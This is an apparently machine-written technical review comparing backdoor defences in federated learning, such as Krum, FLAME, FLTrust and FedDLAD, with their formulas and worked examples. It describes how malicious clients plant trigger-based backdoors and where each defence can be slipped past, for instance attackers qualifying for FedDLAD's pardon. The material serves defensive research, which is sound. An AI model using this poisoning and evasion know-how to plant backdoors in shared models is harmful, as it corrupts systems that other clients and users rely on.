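# Backdoor defences in federated learning compared on keeping benign parameters, number of inspections, clipping by layer and non-IID data

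## Federated learning, backdoors and the four points of comparison

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, which each keep their own data. A central server coordinates the training without seeing the data. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

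Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which run on the server. They differ in how many benign parameters they keep, how many times they inspect clients' updates, whether they clip each update as a whole or layer by layer, and how well they work when data are distributed differently across clients (non-IID).

### One training round

In each training round, the server sends the current global model w to some or all of the clients. Each client k trains it on its own data for a few passes, producing a slightly different model, w_k. The difference Δ_k = w_k − w is the client update. It contains one number for each parameter, grouped by neural network layer.

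The clients return their results, and the server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model. The standard rule, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, weights each client by its number of training examples n_k. In the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give, it reads

w_new = w + η · (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

where η is a step size that experimenters often set to 1. A client with 900 examples counts nine times as much as a client with 100. Some studies drop the weights. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, a critical study of backdoor defences, use a plain average in which every selected client counts the same.

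### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker controls one or more clients. On each, it adds the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner, to some of the local images, relabels them as a target class, and trains on the altered and unaltered images together. In the *FedSurrogate* experiments (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), a malicious client does this to 30% of its data. The local model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor, so a malicious update usually contains some useful learning. Averaging adds part of the backdoor to the global model, and later rounds strengthen it. An attacker can also enlarge the update so that more of it survives the averaging. This makes the update unusually long, which clipping, defined below, counters.

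Papers often test defences against three attacks. In the full-trigger attack, often called the centralized backdoor attack (CBA), every malicious client trains with the complete trigger. In the split-trigger attack, or distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains with only one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the complete trigger to activate the backdoor. Neurotoxin confines the malicious update to parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that their later updates do not overwrite the backdoor.

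Much of the split-trigger attack's reputation for being stronger and harder to detect than the full-trigger attack comes from an unfair comparison. The original experiments compared several attackers holding pieces of the trigger with a single attacker holding the whole trigger. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. With the same number of attackers and the same tuning for both versions, splitting the trigger changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and the gains came when the pieces were far apart, at the corners of the image.

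The undefended baseline of Abacha and colleagues fits this. With the same share of malicious clients, the full trigger succeeded on 99.77% of test inputs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the split trigger on only 46.42%. A low success rate against the split-trigger attack may therefore partly reflect a weak attack, so readers need the undefended figure for comparison. Lian and colleagues also found that, in models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, which a test using only the whole trigger would miss.

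### The honest-majority assumption

A server with no trusted data can only judge clients by comparing them with each other. Most defences of this kind therefore assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than N/2 of the N clients are malicious. Abacha and colleagues' method relies on this assumption directly. It groups similar updates and provisionally treats the largest group as honest, even if attackers formed that group.

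The assumption concerns all clients, but the server receives updates only from those it selects for the round. Sun and colleagues point out that under random selection the number of malicious clients varies from round to round, following a hypergeometric distribution (the distribution for draws without replacement). How often malicious clients outnumber honest ones depends on the setup. Ye and colleagues simulate 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and select 25 per round, so this happens in about 0.7% of rounds. With ten clients, four of them malicious, and five selected per round, it happens in 26%. It cannot happen under the default settings of Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, because only ten of their 50 clients are malicious and the server selects 25. It can happen at the higher malicious shares they also test, which go up to one half.

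### Four measures

Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. A defence that discards too much of benign clients' updates lowers this accuracy.

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's target label. Some papers, including that of Ye and colleagues, call it backdoor accuracy. Lian and colleagues more carefully count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set by labelling the target-class inputs correctly.

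The remaining two measures concern clients instead of test inputs, and they apply only to defences that flag clients. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign clients that it flags. Ye and colleagues report the true-negative rate, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. In a small federation, one client can change these rates a lot. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, missing one attacker lowers the true-positive rate for that round from 100% to 75%, and flagging one benign client raises the false-positive rate from 0% to 6.25%.

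There is no common standard for a successful defence. Ye and colleagues require an attack success rate below 20% and a loss of main-task accuracy of at most 3%. Abacha and colleagues require an attack success rate below 5% but allow a 5% loss of accuracy. A defence with a 12% attack success rate and no loss of accuracy meets the first standard but not the second, so the measured rates are more useful than whether a paper judges a defence successful.

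### Uneven data and the Dirichlet α

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example comes independently from one common distribution. Clients' data are rarely like that. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, built a widely used benchmark around three ways in which they differ:

- **Label skew:** clients hold different mixes of classes, as when a specialised hospital sees mostly the diseases it treats.
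- **Feature skew:** the same class looks different from client to client, as handwriting does.
- **Quantity skew:** some clients hold far more data than others, as a large bank does compared with a small one.

Many defences look for outliers, on the assumption that malicious updates lie far from a cluster of honest ones. Ye and colleagues argue that non-IID data undermine this assumption, because honest updates then also differ from each other.

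Experimenters usually simulate label skew by dividing an ordinary dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the split more uneven. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 among 30 clients. At α = 1000 every client had all ten classes in equal proportions, and at α = 0.03 some clients lacked certain classes.

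Defence papers mostly use settings between those extremes. The following table shows averages calculated from the distribution's formulas for a client with 500 images and ten classes. The typical clients in the last row are invented examples that match these averages.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | Identical clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random images of one client share a class | 55% | 25% | 10% |
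| Classes with fewer than five images, on average | about 6 | about 2 | none |
| Images per class at a typical client | 340, 120, 35, 5, and six classes with none | 190, 105, 75, 50, 35, 20, 15, 7, 3, 0 | 50 of each |

At α = 0.1, most clients have data from nearly all one or two classes, while at 0.5 they have more data from some classes but still have examples of most others. Papers describe these values inconsistently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe, while Ye and colleagues call it moderate and reserve "highly heterogeneous" for 0.1. Abacha and colleagues run their main experiments at 0.5, and Ding and colleagues at 0.5 and 1, so the "non-IID" data in those papers is less skewed than in Ye and colleagues' hardest setting.

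The same α can mean different things in different papers. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) divides α among all the classes, so with ten classes its α = 1 corresponds to α = 0.1 in the table.

Studies also differ in how they divide the data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) draws a mix of classes for each client and gives every client 3,125 images. Li and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, instead divide each class among the clients. With many clients, both methods produce similar class mixes, but dividing by class also makes client sizes unequal. For 100 clients and ten equally large classes, the standard deviation of client size is about 44% of the mean at α = 0.5 and about 95% at α = 0.1. The strong label skew reported in such studies therefore includes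 a good deal of quantity skew.

### The four points of comparison

**Benign-parameter preservation** means keeping useful parameters in the aggregate, whether they come from a wrongly flagged client or from the harmless parts of a suspect update. A defence can do this for whole updates, layers or single coordinates (the individual numbers in an update). FedDLAD, by Ding and colleagues, has a "pardon" step that restores whole flagged updates if they point in much the same direction as the trusted ones. FedSurrogate works on layers. It replaces only those that differ most between clients, using the corresponding layers from a similar trusted client, and keeps the rest at a reduced weight. FedDLAD also works on single coordinates, reversing the sign of any value that lies far outside the range of the other clients' values.

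The false-positive rate does not measure how much of a wrongly flagged client's contribution is lost. A defence that excludes the client discards all of it, whereas FedSurrogate discards only part.

**Single-pass inspection** means that the defence decides once per round which updates to trust and does not check that decision later in the round. A new decision in the next round does not count as a second check, because the server has by then built any earlier mistake into the global model. Ding and colleagues call single-pass methods "single-layer" detection and their own method "dual-layer", but these layers are stages of inspection, not layers of the neural network. A "single-layer" defence may therefore examine every layer of the model.

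**Whole-update and per-layer clipping** limit how far one client can move the model in one round. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, set out both rules. Their purpose was privacy: they wanted to bound the influence of any one user before adding noise. Sun and colleagues later tested whole-update clipping against backdoors. With C as the bound and ‖Δ‖ as the length of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), whole-update clipping replaces Δ by

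Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

An update shorter than C passes unchanged. A longer one shrinks to length C, with every parameter scaled by the same factor, so its direction stays the same. Per-layer clipping applies the rule to each layer j separately, with its own bound C_j:

Δ(j) · min(1, C_j/‖Δ(j)‖)

Clipping each layer separately can shrink layers by different factors, which may change the direction of the whole update. If layer i is clipped to length C_i, the total length of the update for a model with m layers cannot exceed √(C_1² + … + C_m²). Per-layer bounds also prevent a client from putting all of its permitted change into one layer, which a bound on the whole update allows.

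McMahan and colleagues prefer separate bounds because update lengths can differ vastly between layers, yet in their experiments they gave every layer the same bound, C/√m. This is simple, but it doesn't account for those differences, so clipping will shorten the updates of a layer with naturally long ones more than those of other layers, even at honest clients. The effect of clipping by layer therefore depends heavily on how a defence chooses the C_j.

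A defence can inspect updates layer by layer without clipping them that way. FedSurrogate compares clients by layer and replaces whole layers, but it doesn't limit the norm of any layer. A server can also clip every layer of every update without classifying any client as malicious or benign, and such a defence has no true-positive or false-positive rate to report.

**Robustness to non-IID data** is how little the four measures change as the clients' data become more uneven, with the attack, the model and the share of malicious clients held fixed. Measuring it requires tests at two or more levels of unevenness, so a good result at α = 0.5 alone is not enough. The kind of unevenness also matters, because a defence that works when clients hold very different amounts of data may still fail when they hold different classes.

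## The algorithms as published: defences that judge each update once

The published algorithm is the first thing to read about any defence, because it shows without an experiment what happens to a suspect update, how many times the server judges it, and whether clipping applies to whole updates or to layers. For non-IID data, the algorithm gives only an assumption about what honest updates look like, which experiments have to test. These assumptions are often narrow. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes most existing defences as working only against well-known attack techniques.

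The six schemes below all make one decision per round, and none of them clips layers separately. Five date from 2017 to 2021 and introduced techniques that newer defences still use, such as cosine tests, sign votes and clipping to the median length. The newest, AlignIns, combines all three. The worked examples use the same federation of 20 clients, four of them malicious, so that the schemes can be compared.

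### Krum: keep the update nearest its neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for distributed training in general, where some machines may fail or send arbitrary values, and did not address backdoors. They first proved that even one such machine can make the average equal any vector if it knows what the others will send. Picking the vector with the smallest total distance to the others is hardly safer, because attackers who work together can shift the centre of the whole set and place one of their own vectors there.

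Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. Given n updates, at most f of them malicious, the server computes a score for each client i:

s(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δ_i

Krum adds the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards all the others. In the example federation, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has at most three malicious neighbours, so at least 11 of those distances are to honest updates, and it should be selected only if it lies close to them.

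Krum discards the most honest updates of the six schemes, at least 15 in every round. It also clips nothing, so the selected update is applied at full length. To keep more updates, Blanchard and colleagues suggest m-Krum, which selects an update, removes it from the list and repeats until it has m updates to average. A variant that needs less computation, usually called Multi-Krum, computes the scores once, drops the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their guarantee still holds when the server scores only once.

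The guarantee needs 2f + 2 < n, and it needs honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g. The draws must also be accurate:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the true one, and η is a factor that grows with n and f. For 20 clients and f = 4, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives η ≈ 9.5, so the condition holds only if honest gradients typically differ from the true one by less than about a tenth of its length. They propose meeting this condition with larger training batches, which reduce random sampling error but not the differences caused by clients holding different data.

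### FoolsGold: reduce the weight of clients that resemble each other

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) considers a different attacker, who creates so many fake clients, known as sybils, that honest clients may no longer be the majority. Its defence, FoolsGold, treats similarity between clients' updates as a sign of attack, on the reasoning that sybils share one goal while honest clients each have their own data.

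It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's update to a running total of that client's past updates, H_i.
2. It computes the cosine similarity cs_ij between H_i and H_j for every pair, emphasising the parameters that most affect the model's output, and notes each client's highest value, v_i.
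3. It "pardons" clients by multiplying cs_ij by v_i/v_j wherever v_j is larger than v_i.
4. It sets α_i = 1 − max_j cs_ij and divides every α by the largest one.
5. It replaces α_i by κ(ln[α_i/(1 − α_i)] + 0.5), cutting the result off at 0 and 1.
6. It adds Σ α_i Δ_i to the global model.

With κ = 1, the value Fung and colleagues used, step 5 gives a client no weight if its α after step 4 is below about 0.38, and full weight if it is above about 0.62. The algorithm therefore scales down or removes a flagged update as a whole.

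Pardoning helps honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them, and the most distinctive client in the round has an α of 0.95. Without pardoning (step 3), the honest client would get a weight of about 0.6. With it, the client's similarity to the sybil falls from 0.5 to about 0.26, and the client gets full weight. Pardoning happens before the server assigns any weights, so the server still judges each update only once.

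The algorithm does not limit the length of an update, because Fung and colleagues left oversized updates to other defences. They concede that a lone attacker gets through, because its updates resemble nobody else's, and they suggest adding Multi-Krum for that case. Most of their experiments used neither the history of step 1 nor the emphasis on influential parameters in step 2, which they tested separately.

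### Why Krum and FoolsGold fail on opposite data

Krum relies on honest updates lying close together, while FoolsGold relies on them lying far apart. Simple arithmetic shows how each defence behaves when its assumption is false.

If the 16 honest clients have very different data, any two honest updates might be the same squared distance D apart. The four attackers train on the same poisoned task, so their updates nearly coincide, and each is also a squared distance D from every honest update. An honest client's Krum score is then 14D, while an attacker's is about 11D because three of its 14 nearest neighbours are the other attackers, at almost no distance. Krum therefore selects an attacker, even though attackers are only a fifth of the clients and the condition 2f + 2 < n holds. Multi-Krum drops four honest clients and keeps all four attackers. Fung and colleagues observed this on non-IID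 data, where Multi-Krum removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the sybils' did. FoolsGold handles this case well because only the attackers' updates resemble one another.

When all clients draw their data from one distribution, honest updates cluster together, as Krum requires. But FoolsGold then scores every client as a sybil. If every pair of clients has a similarity of 0.9, every α is 0.1, and the division in step 4 raises them all to 1, so the attackers get full weight too. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports that FoolsGold gave all clients the same or nearly the same weight when honest clients' data were similar.

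Fung and colleagues had found the opposite, that sybils still stood out when honest clients sampled uniformly from all classes. The attacks may explain the difference, because Fung's sybils relabelled every image of one class, whereas the attackers in Ozdayi and colleagues' experiments altered only half, which probably kept their updates closer to honest ones. Small differences in similarity are enough to change the outcome. If honest clients have a similarity of 0.9, attackers with a similarity of 0.95 among themselves keep half their weight, and attackers with 0.97 lose all of it.

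Real federations are likely to fall between these extremes, with some groups of similar clients. FoolsGold would treat two hospitals with the same speciality as sybils and reduce the weight of both, while Krum would tend to favour them over the rest.

### FLTrust: compare each client with a clean server update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid judging clients only against each other. They give the server some data of its own, a "root dataset" of about 100 clean examples that the operator collects and labels by hand. In every round the server trains on these examples just as a client would, which produces a reference update Δ_0. It then computes a trust score for each client, rescales the client's update, and averages:

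T_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_0))

Δ̄_i = Δ_i · ‖Δ_0‖/‖Δ_i‖

global update = Σ T_i Δ̄_i / Σ T_i

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that is more than 90 degrees from the server's. It weights all others in proportion to their cosine similarity to the server's update, so a client at 0.5 has five times the influence of a client at 0.1. It has no intermediate category for flagged clients. A client that trains on both the backdoor and the main task can therefore keep a positive score, and part of its update will enter the model.

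The rescaling applies to the whole update and gives it the same length as the server's own. Unlike clipping, it therefore lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. Cao and colleagues justify the lengthening by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from benign clients.

FLTrust does not need a majority of clients to be honest, but it depends on the 100 examples in its root dataset. If these examples cover little of what an honest client has learned, that client's cosine similarity will be low and its update will contribute little. Cao and colleagues found that the method tolerated a moderate bias towards one class but failed when all the examples came from that class. Their convergence proof holds for any number of malicious clients, but it does not cover non-IID data because it assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution.

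### The robust learning rate: a vote on every coordinate

The defence that Ozdayi and colleagues propose does not judge clients at all. For each coordinate i, meaning each individual parameter, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it, and sets the step size accordingly:

η_i = η if |Σ_k sgn(Δ_k,i)| ≥ θ, and η_i = −η otherwise

The server then multiplies the ordinary weighted average by η_i, coordinate by coordinate. With 20 clients and θ = 8, at least 14 must agree on a parameter's direction. If only 13 agree, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the average. The idea is that attackers and honest clients will disagree on the direction of the parameters that carry the backdoor, so too few clients will agree and the reversal will move the model away from the backdoor.

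This scheme drops no update, but on a disputed coordinate it reverses what honest clients have learned, which can do more harm than leaving that coordinate out. Honest clients can disagree even without an attacker. If 20 honest clients have no common tendency on some parameters, so that each sign is like a coin toss, the vote reaches θ = 8 on only about 12% of those parameters, and the server reverses the other 88%. The averages there are usually small, which limits the damage, but the more clients' data differ, the more parameters are affected. The convergence proof of Ozdayi and colleagues excludes the problem by assuming that the chance of a reversal stays below one quarter.

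They acknowledge that θ is difficult to choose. In principle it should be greater than the number of attackers and no greater than the number of honest clients, which allows any value from 5 to 16 in the example. They chose 4, 7 and 8 in three different set-ups. Because the scheme slows training, they also suggest leaving it off until the model has nearly converged, or until an attack is suspected.

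The vote doesn't depend on an update's length, so an attacker can send an update of any length. Ozdayi and colleagues therefore also tested their scheme with whole-update clipping and added noise. They set the clipping bound at 4 where honest updates had a length of about 6, and at 0.5 where honest lengths were between 1.5 and 2, so clipping shortened typical honest updates in both cases.

### FLAME: cluster, clip, add noise

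Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine three steps that earlier defences had mostly used separately.

In FLAME's filtering step, the server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest outliers. A cluster must contain at least n/2 + 1 of the n clients, or 11 out of 20, so there can be only one. The server keeps that cluster and drops all other clients. Some older methods always split clients into two groups and discarded the smaller, which removed honest clients even when nobody was attacking. FLAME can keep everyone, and it can also treat several unrelated backdoors as separate outliers.

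**Clipping.** The server applies whole-update clipping to the remaining updates. The bound, S, is the median length of all n updates, including the rejected ones, so it stays within the range of honest lengths as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, even if the filter has made mistakes.

**Noise.** After averaging the clipped updates with equal weights, the server adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the global model, with standard deviation

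σ = λ · S, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The quantities ε and δ come from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for hiding any single record's influence. Smaller values mean stronger protection and more noise.

FLAME has three stages but inspects each update only once, in the filter. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise, treating honest clients and undetected attackers the same way, and never brings back a client that the filter has dropped. Nguyen and colleagues intend the filter to catch only backdoored models that point in a clearly different direction, and they rely on clipping and noise to weaken the others.

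Those steps also affect honest clients. About half of all updates are longer than the median, so FLAME shortens many honest updates in every round, even without an attack. In *Fedward*, a later defence, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a low bound removes critical information from benign clients. They instead base the bound on the number of clients that pass the filter, so if 16 of 20 pass, the bound is the 16th value in the list of lengths. They do not state in their pseudocode that the list is sorted, but if it runs from shortest to longest, at most four updates exceed the bound, compared with ten under FLAME's rule.

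The noise formula has a similar drawback. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as σ. To keep it no longer than the median update, λ must be at most 0.001, which at δ = 0.00001 means an ε of at least about 4,800. An ε that large gives practically no differential privacy guarantee, so any protection from so little noise has to be shown by experiment.

The description is also unclear about which vectors FLAME compares. The text refers to distances between updates, but the formula and the pseudocode use the complete local models, w + Δ_i. If two updates are at right angles to each other and to w, and each is a tenth as long as w, the cosine distance is 1 between the updates but about 0.01 between the models. Someone who reimplements FLAME from the text may therefore build a different filter from someone who follows the pseudocode.

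FLAME's filter needs more than half of the clients to be similar enough in direction to form a dense group, although Nguyen and colleagues state that FLAME makes no assumption about how clients' data are distributed. When honest clients differ widely, those at the edge become outliers. Chen and colleagues argue that a minimum cluster size alone gives no clear distance at which a model counts as malicious and can mislead the filter on non-IID data.

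### AlignIns: two tests of direction

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu present AlignIns, which reuses the cosine test and the sign vote but applies them to whole clients. They argue that update magnitudes are a poor sign of a stealthy backdoor, and that the cosine between two complete updates misses finer differences and is easily distorted when honest clients vary.

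One test measures the cosine between a client's update and the current global model w. The other starts with a vote. For each parameter the server records the sign that most updates share. It then looks only at the k largest entries of a client's update, ignoring the many small ones whose signs mean little, and calculates the share that match the majority:

ρ_i = 1 − (mismatched signs among the k largest entries)/k

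The server converts both results into a score that shows how unusual the client is:

z = (x − median)/standard deviation

AlignIns keeps a client's update only if both of its scores lie within fixed limits, and otherwise discards the whole update. The limits apply in both directions, so AlignIns also removes updates that agree unusually closely with the majority. It then clips each remaining update as a whole to the median length of these updates and takes a plain average.

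FLAME and AlignIns both clip updates to a median length. FLAME includes rejected updates when computing the median, in case the filter was wrong about them. AlignIns leaves them out so that, if the filter was right, the bound depends only on benign clients. The choice makes little difference in the example federation. If all four attackers send very long updates, FLAME's bound lies between the lengths of the 10th and 11th shortest benign updates. AlignIns's bound lies between those of the 8th and 9th if its filter removes all the attackers and no benign clients.

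A limit on z that works against a few attackers may let a larger group through. Extreme values do not move the median much, but they enlarge the standard deviation, which lowers their own scores. If four of 20 clients share the same extreme value, their score cannot exceed 2.5, however extreme that value is. If 30% of clients are malicious, the maximum is about 2.2. Xu and colleagues recommend small limits where robustness matters most, and accept that this can reduce main-task accuracy.

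The robustness theorem for AlignIns allows data to vary between clients, assuming only that honest clients' gradients differ from their average by a bounded amount. In practice, an honest client with rare classes may still send an update with an unusual sign pattern, and the server then discards the whole update.

### What a single pass saves

Five of the six schemes need only the updates that clients already send, while FLTrust also needs a small dataset. The six still differ considerably in what they require of the server.

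| Scheme | Comparisons per round | What the server must hold | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | every pair of clients | nothing extra | f, and m for m-Krum |
| FoolsGold | every pair of clients | a running total for each client | κ |
| FLTrust | one per client | about 100 clean examples | the examples |
| Robust learning rate | one vote per parameter | nothing extra | θ |
| FLAME | every pair of clients | nothing extra | ε and δ |
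| AlignIns | two per client, plus one vote per parameter | nothing extra | k and two limits |

Judging each update once most obviously saves computation. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, but 1,000 clients form 499,500, and each comparison may cover millions of parameters. Repeating such work adds to the computation, and Blanchard and colleagues note that m-Krum takes m times as much as Krum. The saving hardly matters for small federations, where Fung and colleagues measured less than 1.5 seconds for FoolsGold with 50 clients.

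Most single-pass schemes also keep nothing from one round to the next, so they can judge a client the first time it appears. FoolsGold is the exception, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) says its memory use and pairwise comparisons limit its scalability. In Ozdayi and colleagues' largest experiment, which had 3,383 clients and a model of 1.2 million parameters, a full history would take about 16 gigabytes. It would also fill slowly, because the server selected 1% of the clients in each round and an average client took part only five times in 500 rounds.

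Defences with fewer stages also have fewer settings. This is an advantage because the right values often depend on the number of attackers, which the server does not know. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* makes this explicit by writing Krum with an estimate f̂ that may differ from the true f. Published comparisons often avoid the problem. Fung and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both gave Krum the exact number of attackers, and both acknowledged that this helped it. Any further inspection would normally add its own threshold, which would be difficult to set for the same reason.

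### Why its mistakes go uncorrected

These defences make a new decision each round, so random errors even out over time, but errors caused by non-IID data can persist because a client's data stay much the same. If a clinic is the only one that treats a certain disease, its update will look unusual in every round it joins. A filter such as AlignIns's may then drop the clinic's update every time, and the global model may never learn to recognise the disease.

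Missing an attacker also makes later detection harder. Once part of the backdoor is in the global model, the attackers need to change less, so their next updates are likely to look more like honest ones.

Schemes that adjust the weights of updates make less drastic errors than schemes that exclude updates. FLTrust, for example, may give an unusual honest client a low score and still use some of its update. But it can also use some of a malicious update, which is why Xu and colleagues regard such methods as inherently limited.

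The clipping in FLAME and AlignIns, and the noise in FLAME, reduce the influence of an attacker that the filter has missed, but they do not restore the contribution of an honest client that the filter has wrongly removed. That requires either inspecting the flagged updates again, as in FedDLAD, or keeping their harmless parts, as in FedSurrogate.

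## The algorithms as published: second checks and partial removal

FedDLAD, by Ding and colleagues, checks flagged clients a second time and readmits some of their updates in full. FedSurrogate, by Abacha and colleagues, also readmits some flagged clients and keeps the less disputed layers of the others' updates. Six other schemes use some of the same ideas in simpler or more specialised forms. None of the eight schemes clips layers separately, although several inspect them separately.

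### FedDLAD: flag, flip and pardon

In each round, FedDLAD's server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models and uses these distances to give each client an outlier score. Clients with high scores form an untrusted group, and the others form a trusted group.
2. For every coordinate, it finds the lower and upper quartiles, Q1 and Q3, of all clients' values, trusted or not. It reverses the sign of any value below Q1 − µ(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + µ(Q3 − Q1).
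3. It averages the trusted updates, weighting clients by their number of training examples, to obtain a reference update φ.
4. It computes the cosine similarity cs_i between φ and each untrusted update, ignores clients whose value is not above 0, and pardons the n clients with the highest values. It averages their updates in proportion to cs_i, which gives the pardoned update ψ.
5. It adds (t·φ + p·ψ)/(t + p) to the global model, where t is the number of trusted clients and p the number of pardoned ones.

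The score in step 1 is the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF). Starting from one client, the algorithm builds a chain through its nearest neighbours, always adding the closest one not yet in the chain, and averages the lengths of the links. It then divides this average by the corresponding figure for the client's neighbours. A score near 1 means the client is about as well connected as those around it. This works for groups of different density, but it can miss a small group of attackers. For example, if the algorithm uses three neighbours, four nearly identical malicious models have only each other as neighbours, so all four score about 1.

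Step 2 is meant for attackers who have got into the trusted group. Suppose that on one parameter the 16 honest clients of the example federation have values around 0.02 and the four attackers have 0.20. The plain average is 0.056. Setting the attackers' values to zero lowers it to 0.016, and reversing their signs lowers it to −0.024. Like the robust learning rate, the flip pushes the model away from the backdoor, but here it also moves the parameter in the opposite direction from every honest client.

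The server also flips the signs of unusual honest values. The only clinic that treats a certain disease may have some values far outside the quartiles, and the server then reverses what the clinic has learned instead of ignoring it. A later pardon does not restore the original signs. How often this happens depends on µ and on how the values are distributed. With µ = 1.5, the usual choice in statistics, about 0.7% of values fall outside the range under a normal distribution and 6.25% under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. In a model with a million parameters, that is between 7,000 and 62,500 reversed values per client.

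Quartiles also stop working once attackers make up more than a quarter of the clients selected in a round. If seven of 25 selected clients push a parameter far in the same direction, Q3 is a malicious value, and the permitted range can stretch to include all seven. In the default settings of Ding and colleagues, ten of the 50 clients are malicious, and the server selects at least seven of them in about 14% of rounds.

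Attackers can easily qualify for the pardon in step 4. They train on the main task too, so their updates will often point within 90 degrees of the trusted average. Suppose COF isolates exactly the four attackers. If n is at least 4 and their similarities are positive, the server readmits all four with a combined weight of 4/20, the same as in a plain average. Only the reversed coordinates then protect the model. A small n reduces this risk but also leaves out more honest clients. The result therefore depends heavily on n, µ and the cut-off for the outlier score, but Ding and colleagues do not give values for any of them in their paper.

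FedDLAD has no limit on the length of an update. Reversing signs leaves the length unchanged, so an oversized update stays oversized.

### FedSurrogate: replace the disputed layers

FedSurrogate has three stages. It begins by looking for the layers on which clients disagree most, on the reasoning that attackers push a few layers towards the backdoor while honest clients do not. For each layer ℓ, the server averages the cosine distance over all pairs of the N clients:

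d_ℓ = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(Δ_i(ℓ), Δ_j(ℓ))), summed over all pairs i < j

It divides each result by the median over all layers. The published rule selects layers that score above 1 + σ · MAD, where σ sets the sensitivity and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median. In the experiments, however, Abacha and colleagues took the five highest-scoring layers. The server runs HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME also uses, on these "critical" layers only. The largest cluster, which must contain at least half the clients plus one, becomes the provisional trusted group, and all other clients become suspects.

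Disagreement between honest clients can decide which layers count as critical. Of the 190 pairs in the example federation, 120 consist of two honest clients and 64 of an honest client and an attacker. If honest clients are 0.2 apart on a backdoored layer and attackers are 1.0 away from them, the layer scores about 0.46. A harmless layer on which all clients are 0.6 apart scores higher. Taking five layers instead of one is more likely to include the backdoored layer, but on non-IID data some of the five may be unrelated to the attack.

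The smaller of the two networks in the experiments has only four layers, fewer than the five chosen as critical. Unless the software counts a layer's weights and biases separately, all four layers are critical, and FedSurrogate replaces all of them instead of only some.

The second stage re-checks both groups. It always uses the same layers, chosen in advance for each network, so that scores from different rounds are comparable. On these layers, w_j is client j's weights, w* is the average of all clients' weights, and g* is the average update. Each client receives the score

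ŝ_j = cos(w_j − w*, g*)

The server rescales the scores in each round so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It keeps a running mean s_j for each client over all the rounds in which it has scored that client, and then makes two corrections:

- A trusted client becomes a suspect if s_j is above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), with the quartiles taken over the trusted group.
- A suspect returns if s_j ≤ ε, where ε = min(ζ, the median score of the suspects). Abacha and colleagues set ζ to 0.4.

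Because ε never exceeds the median, the server can readmit only about half of the suspects in a round. If there are nine suspects with different scores, at most five return. That is enough to readmit all the honest clients when four of the suspects are attackers, but if only one is, at least three honest clients stay under suspicion. If the suspects are exactly the four attackers, the median alone would readmit two of them, but the cap ζ keeps out any that score above 0.4.

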